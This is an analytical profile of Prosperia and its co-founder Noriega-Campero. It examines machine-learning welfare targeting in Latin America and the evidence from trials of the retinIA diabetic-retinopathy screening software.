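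Ten months later, IDB Lab wrote that almost a million people whom the old systems had misclassified were now correctly included in the protection systems of Colombia, Costa Rica and Panama. It credited the work to Prosperia, the company Noriega-Campero had co-founded. He has claimed that the work was implemented in those three countries and Honduras. Cantú describes updated models in those four countries and the Dominican Republic.

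Several governments therefore probably did adopt new models. The evidence that a million people gained benefits is much weaker, because none of these accounts records how many people started or stopped receiving money after the change. The estimate also depends on governments giving every place they free up to a poor household, when they could save the money instead. Before redesigning SISBEN, the planning department complained that the share of people with qualifying scores was rising while poverty fell, and Lopez saw the redesign as an attempt to reduce the number who could claim.

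Prosperia also built a version of the platform from the 2020 paper. IDB Lab's plan set aside $150,000 for it in Costa Rica, with another $37,500 from local partners. Data-Pop Alliance was to administer the grant. Officials would use the platform to compare possible emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could vary the target population, eligibility rules, amount and budget, and see the simulated effect on poverty. The minister and deputy minister for social development had already tried an early version.

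A second module would use satellite images to find extreme poverty down to the city block. Social workers usually look for new beneficiaries in districts that are poor on average, so they miss poor families who live elsewhere. The plan postponed this module until after the pandemic, when social workers would be available to help calibrate it.

IDB Lab's target was for the project to lift 30,000 households above the poverty line. Prosperia was responsible for the evaluation as well as the software, and the budget for evaluation and publicity together was only $12,000.

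### An appeal to effective altruists

In 2021 Noriega-Campero posted *Improving the lives of millions of Latin Americans through better welfare targeting algorithms* under his full name on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how their money or careers can do the most good. The post links to the 2020 paper.

He argued that very simple linear formulas determine how much welfare more than 50 million Latin Americans receive. A small change to a formula can add or remove hundreds of thousands of recipients, and the benefits often make up more than half of a recipient's income. Yet few machine-learning researchers work on these formulas, and few organizations fund this work. He called the work "the highest point of leverage for social good that I believe exists" and invited readers to write to him at Prosperia.

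The argument from scale is good, because even a modest improvement to a formula that covers millions of people affects many of them, whether it comes from machine learning or a better survey. The claim about leverage needs more support than scale alone. Noriega-Campero gave no estimate of cost per person helped and no comparison with other causes, and he was recommending a field in which his own company sold its services. The World Bank's reading also weakens the suggestion that a shortage of machine-learning engineers holds these systems back.

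### When incomes change

Both the old formulas and most of the newer models estimate what a household normally earns, but poor people's incomes vary a lot. To test how much this matters, Beuermann and colleagues followed a random sample of SISBEN households before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis. That year 55% of the households had a job disrupted, and such shocks reduced income per person by 47%. A standard proxy means test missed 30% of the extremely poor in 2019 and 35% in 2020.

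Colombia lets families ask for a new survey when their circumstances change. In the researchers' simulation, updating the record of a family's possessions barely helped, probably because people who lose a job still have most of their possessions at first. Adding data on job losses and other shocks reduced exclusion and raised the researchers' measure of social welfare, which gives most weight to the poorest, by 12%. More flexible models could increase these gains, so machine learning may be more useful with these data than with the standard questions.

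But a cruder remedy did better. It kept the old formula, raised the eligibility line by 30% and paid everyone less to stay within budget. This reduced exclusion error by almost half and raised welfare by 21%. However, more people who weren't extremely poor received benefits, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the poorest less extra weight. If a government can't reduce payments, raising the line costs 36% more, compared with 8% more for the method that uses data on shocks. Better prediction is thus most valuable where money is tight and payments are hard to cut.

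Prosperia leads an IDB-supported project on climate shocks and natural disasters in Barbados, Colombia, Honduras and Uruguay, according to its partner Data-Pop Alliance. The project is meant to map which populations are at risk before a disaster and how badly it affected them afterwards.

Phone records are another possible source of new data. They are cheap, but they carry the privacy risks that Noriega-Campero measured at MIT. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, using data from Bangladesh and Togo. In Bangladesh, they tried to identify the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households for payments of $300. The proxy means test was the most accurate method. Predicting poverty from phone use was more cost-effective when a programme had to screen many households for a small budget, and the researchers estimated that it would be the best choice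 for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. It would probably be less useful in a country like Colombia, which has already surveyed about half its population.

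## Founding Prosperia and testing its eye-screening software

Noriega-Campero founded Prosperia with his cousin Cristina Campero Peredo, its chief executive. She studied biochemistry and pharmaceutical science and worked as a consultant at McKinsey, where she learned through public healthcare projects how great a burden diabetes is in Mexico. The idea for the company came from a conversation between the cousins about his work in AI, according to Cartier Women's Initiative's *Cristina Campero Peredo* (2026), a profile for an entrepreneurship award.

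They began with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by high blood sugar. Patients often notice nothing until the damage is irreversible, so doctors recommend an eye examination at least once a year. Mexico has too few specialists to examine everyone with diabetes that often. In July 2024 it had 4,213 registered ophthalmologists and more than 15 million adults with diabetes, according to *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025). That is about 3,600 patients per ophthalmologist.

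Prosperia's main product, retinIA, checks photographs of the retina for signs of eye disease. An optician or nurse takes the photograph, and the software recommends whether the patient should see an ophthalmologist. Campero told Ramos Montoya (2025), in *Our goal is to prevent blindness through early detection with AI*, that Mexico had no clear rules for medical software when the company started. This left the company without a set process to follow, but also let it present retinIA as a screening tool that doesn't give a definitive diagnosis.

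### One name for two kinds of work

Sources disagree about when Prosperia began. The cousins said January 2020, according to *Prosperia, a Startup That Seeks To Prevent Chronic Diseases With Artificial Intelligence* (Pérez, 2022). According to *Female Led AI-Based Startup PROSPERiA Raises Seed Investment* (Bello, 2022), the company's products launched in 2021. Luis Fernando Cantú, who worked with Noriega-Campero on poverty targeting, dates his job at Prosperia to 2019 in *Efecto de la expansión de programas de protección social en Costa Rica* (Cantú Díaz de León, Villegas López and Hernández González, 2024).

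All three dates could be right. The work on poverty targeting was already under way in 2019, and Prosperia piloted its health services free for a year, so it may have begun charging for them in 2021.

The health business's legal name is Prosperia Salud S.A. de C.V., according to Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues (2024), *Comparative Performance of retinIA, an AI-powered Ophthalmic Screening Tool, and First-Year Residents*. The social-policy work has been called ProsperIA Labs, in a pandemic-era plan by Data-Pop Alliance, and ProsperIA Social, in The Org's staff profile *Yandy Rodríguez*. The two sides have shared a brand and some staff, since Cantú has worked on both health and social projects. It is unclear whether they are separate companies.

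Noriega-Campero was Prosperia's chief technology officer in 2022. In May 2025, Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues listed him as an employee in its Tech & Intelligence Department, without giving a job title. He probably still had a technical role then, but it is unclear whether he remains chief technology officer.

### From selling software to running screenings

In July 2022 Prosperia raised US$2 million in seed funding from Cardo Health, a Swedish fund that invests in healthcare companies. This brought its total funding to about US$2.25 million. The company had screened 10,000 patients by then, and Campero told Bello that the goal for 2022 was to reach 10,000 a month.

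The total had passed 95,000 patients by March 2025, an average of about 2,700 a month since the funding round. A year later it had passed 150,000, an average of about 4,600 a month over that year. The pace is rising but is still less than half of the 2022 goal.

Campero describes one reason in a column, Campero Peredo (2025), *Challenge of AI-Based Ophthalmic Screening in Underserved Markets*. Prosperia had planned to sell software to healthcare providers, but many hesitated to buy retinal cameras or train people to use them. The company therefore hired and trained its own opticians and began running screening campaigns for clients. This removed an obstacle for the clients, but unlike a pure software company, Prosperia needs more people and cameras as it grows.

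The number of patients with a problem is harder to interpret than the number screened. Ramos Montoya reported retinal problems in 16,000 of the first 95,000 patients, while the Cartier Women's Initiative profile reports "cause for concern" in 78,000 of 150,000. The second count is 62,000 higher, but only about 55,000 more people had been screened, so the two counts must use different definitions. The later one probably includes more than retinal disease. None of these accounts gives the number of cases an ophthalmologist later confirmed.

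Prosperia also worked with Pro Mujer, a women's organization, on eye-health campaigns in Mexico City and Hidalgo in 2024. Pro Mujer has since announced a new agreement to include screenings in its community health campaigns. Prosperia will offer preferential prices and technical support, and the two will look for funding together. The announcement doesn't include a target for the number of women screened.

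In June 2026 Campero won first place for Latin America and the Caribbean in the Cartier Women's Initiative, which carries a US$100,000 award, as The Time Place Magazine's *Cartier Women's Initiative 2026* (2026) reported. At the time, Prosperia had 16.5 full- and part-time staff and agreements with the drug companies Bayer and Roche. It was also developing a way to assess cardiovascular risk from the same retinal photograph.

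### The 2021 trial

Noriega-Campero, writing as Alejandro Noriega, was the first author of the first published test of the software, and his co-authors included Pentland and Almaatouq. In *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (2021), Noriega, Meizner and colleagues trained a neural network on 57,146 photographs, mostly from primary care clinics in California. The program shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more indicates "referable" disease, which means the patient should see an ophthalmologist. Doctors grade retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and the last three grades count as referable.

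The trial took place at the Asociación para Evitar la Ceguera, an eye hospital in Mexico City. Three retina specialists there graded photographs of 100 Mexican patients, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. Half the photographs showed disease that warranted referral. Seventeen doctors training as retina specialists then judged 45 photographs each. They judged the first 15 without the software. For the other 30, they saw the software's answer, either on its own or with an explanation, which consisted of a bar showing its confidence and a heat map of the areas that counted most towards referral.

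The table shows the results and how they would apply to a hypothetical 1,000 people, 80 of whom have referable disease. This 8% prevalence is close to the 7.9% in the large international set of photographs on which the researchers also tested the software.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found, of 80 | False alarms, of 920 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
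| Residents alone | 87.3% | 86.8% | 70 | 121 | 63% |
| Residents with the answer | 93.3% | 89.3% | 75 | 98 | 57% |
| Residents with the answer and explanation | 91.5% | 79.0% | 73 | 193 | 73% |
| Software alone | 95.2% | 90.0% | 76 | 92 | 55% |

In every row, most alarms would be false because healthy people outnumber ill people by more than 11 to 1. In the trial, which had equal numbers of healthy and ill people, only about 10% of the alarms from residents who saw the answer would have been false.

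Screening could still be useful at 8% prevalence. The software would send 168 of 1,000 people to an ophthalmologist, and it would miss 4 of the 80 who need one. Campero told Pérez in 2022 that the company's assessments were 95% effective, 6% more than an ophthalmologist's. A patient who hears this could easily think a positive result is 95% certain, when at this prevalence it would be right 45% of the time.

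Even these estimates may be too favourable. The researchers excluded poor photographs, and of the 50 patients without referable disease, 49 had no visible retinopathy and only 1 had a mild case. The trial therefore barely tested whether the software could tell mild disease from moderate, which should be the hardest judgment. A clinic with many mild cases would probably see more false alarms.

All the residents worked alone before working with help, so some of their improvement could come from practice with the website or the photographs. The gain in sensitivity from seeing the answer was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

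The two kinds of help alternated at random, so the comparison between them is better controlled. Adding the explanation reduced specificity by about 10 points and sensitivity by about 2. Some residents found the heat maps useful but the confidence bar confusing. The heat maps may also have contributed to the drop in specificity, since a highlighted patch on a healthy retina could look like a reason to refer the patient.

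retinIA still provides heat maps, though it now makes them by a different method. Campero Peredo argues that physicians may struggle to trust the software if they can't see the reasons for its result, but the trial suggests that an explanation can also make their decisions worse. Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues did not test the new heat maps with doctors and recommended that a future study do so.

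### Can a doctor and software together beat either?

In his dissertation, Noriega-Campero claimed that humans and machines together can do better than either alone, and one of his applications was detecting diabetic retinopathy. The published trial supports only half of this claim. Residents who saw the software's answer did better than residents working alone, but the software alone did slightly better than both groups.

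On both measures, seeing the answer moved the residents about three quarters of the way from their own performance to the software's. Suppose that whenever a resident disagreed with the software, they tossed two coins and kept their own answer only if both came up heads. Their expected sensitivity would be:

¼ × 87.3% + ¾ × 95.2% = 93.2%

The same calculation gives a specificity of 89.2%. The actual results were 93.3% and 89.3%. These averages show no sign that the residents could tell when the software was wrong, though they may have reasoned carefully about each case. To beat the software, they would have had to overrule it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

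The trial doesn't refute the dissertation's claim, because the software led the assisted residents by only 1.9 points in sensitivity, or about one photograph in 50. The paper also reports the software's results inconsistently, giving a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 90% in one place, but 93.3% and 86.8% in another. The second pair of figures means more false alarms, and accepting more false alarms should never reduce the number of cases found. The safest conclusion is that the software and the assisted residents performed about equally well.

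A hybrid of doctor and software should help more when the doctor has information the software lacks. In the trial, both had only the photograph. The next study compared the software with doctors who had examined the patients in person.

### The 2025 hospital study

By 2024 Prosperia had rebuilt the software. Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues trained the new version on 91,884 photographs from optical shops and clinics in several Mexican states. It uses images of 512 by 512 pixels, about five times as many pixels as before, so that tiny lesions stay visible. It also screens for other retinal diseases and for signs of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

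For glaucoma, the software measures the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc. A large cup is a warning sign. If the disc is 100 pixels high and the cup 65, the cup-to-disc ratio is 0.65. The study counted patients as glaucoma suspects if experts measured a ratio of at least 0.6, or if the ratios in their two eyes differed by more than 0.2. These patients needed further tests and did not necessarily have glaucoma.

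The study included 435 adults who came for a first examination at Conde de Valenciana, an eye hospital in Mexico City, in February and March 2024. First-year residents examined and diagnosed them, and retinIA analysed photographs of their eyes. Experts then marked the same photographs to provide the correct answers. The researchers also calculated the results of a hybrid rule that counts a case as positive if either the resident or the software does.

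Working back from the published percentages gives these approximate numbers of patients. The hybrid's specificity for retinal disease comes from the 2024 preprint.

| Who decides | Retinal disease found, of 156 | False alarms, of 239 | Glaucoma suspects found, of 46 | False alarms, of 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 81 | 23 | 23 | 19 |
| retinIA | 119 | 10 | 29 | 11 |
| Either one | 131 | 30 | 37 | 27 |

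The software's advantage was clearest for retinal disease. Its sensitivity was 90.1% for disease with a medium or high risk of vision loss, compared with 63.0% for the residents. For high-risk disease alone, sensitivity was 100% for the software and 80.5% for the residents. The software's specificity was also higher, at 95.8% compared with 90.4%. For glaucoma suspects, the software had a sensitivity of 63.0% and a specificity of 94.5%, compared with 50.0% and 90.5% for the residents, but both differences could be due to chance.

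The either-positive rule finds at least as many cases as the software alone, because it keeps every case the software flags. It also keeps every false alarm, so its value depends on how many extra cases it finds for each extra false alarm.

For medium- and high-risk retinal disease, the hybrid's small gain over the software alone does not justify the extra false alarms. The hybrid found about 75 of 81 cases, compared with 73 for the software, but the residents added 20 false alarms.

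For glaucoma, the hybrid did better, finding 37 of the 46 suspects with 27 false alarms. A clinic could find as many by lowering the software's threshold, but this would cause 39 false alarms. This is better evidence for the dissertation's claim than the 2021 trial, because the hybrid beat the software at the same sensitivity. But it is a calculation on 245 patients from one hospital, and the residents never saw the software's answers, so the study can't show how they would have responded to them.

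### Photographs the software could not read

The glaucoma results cover just over half of the 435 patients. The software rejected the photographs of 38.4% of patients as too poor to measure the cup and disc, while the three experts could not agree on a usable measurement for 21.4%. The residents, who examined the patients in person, recorded a cup-to-disc ratio for 95.4%. When the researchers switched off the quality check, the software gave nearly everyone a result, but its specificity was only 80.3% on the images that it would otherwise have rejected and that the experts could grade.

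The software could not assess 9.2% of patients for retinal disease. The residents diagnosed cataracts in about a quarter of this group, and bleeding inside the eye or a detached retina in another 15%. Such conditions can hide the retina from the camera, and bleeding and detachment are emergencies or close to it. The 100% sensitivity for high-risk disease excludes the patients the software could not assess. Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues concluded that patients with unreadable photographs still need an examination in person.

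The method of comparison may also have favoured the software. The experts judged retinal disease from photographs, as the software does, so if a resident found disease outside the photographed area, the study could count it as a false alarm. The researchers took the residents' diagnoses from medical records, so a resident who noticed a mild problem but didn't write it down would appear to have missed it. First-year residents are also easier to outperform than experienced ophthalmologists, though the comparison is realistic because they often carry out first consultations at Mexican eye hospitals.

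Prosperia and the hospital paid for the study. Noriega-Campero and the first author were Prosperia employees, and two other authors had been consultants for the company. The paper discloses all this, and it reports weaknesses such as the rejected photographs in detail. But no independent team has yet repeated the comparison, and the choice of residents, patients and thresholds could affect the result.

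The main results do not compare error rates between men and women or between age groups, which is surprising given Noriega-Campero's research on fairness. Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues warned that diseases more common among men or younger people might be underrepresented in the training data, because 65% of the patients were women and the average age was 52.

### From a referral to saved sight

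Neither study measured whether patients kept their sight. Screening can prevent blindness only if the patient sees an ophthalmologist, gets a correct diagnosis and receives treatment in time. Campero told Ramos Montoya that retinIA helps people who didn't know they had a problem and might otherwise have lost vision permanently. This is plausible because early treatment works, but the number of people it has helped this way is unknown.

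RETINA-IA, a public project in the Mexican state of Jalisco, has a name similar to that of Prosperia's product but is separate from it. *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023) reports that the project screened 1,053 patients at three clinics between August 2021 and March 2022. About 29% had a retinal problem they hadn't known about, and the project arranged hospital appointments for them in less than a week. Its staff then followed up to learn what treatment the hospital had prescribed and whether the patients had started it.

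Prosperia could collect the same information from the people it refers. To measure how much sight the screenings save, researchers would also need to test patients' vision over several years and include a comparison group, such as patients at clinics that introduce retinIA a year or two later than others.
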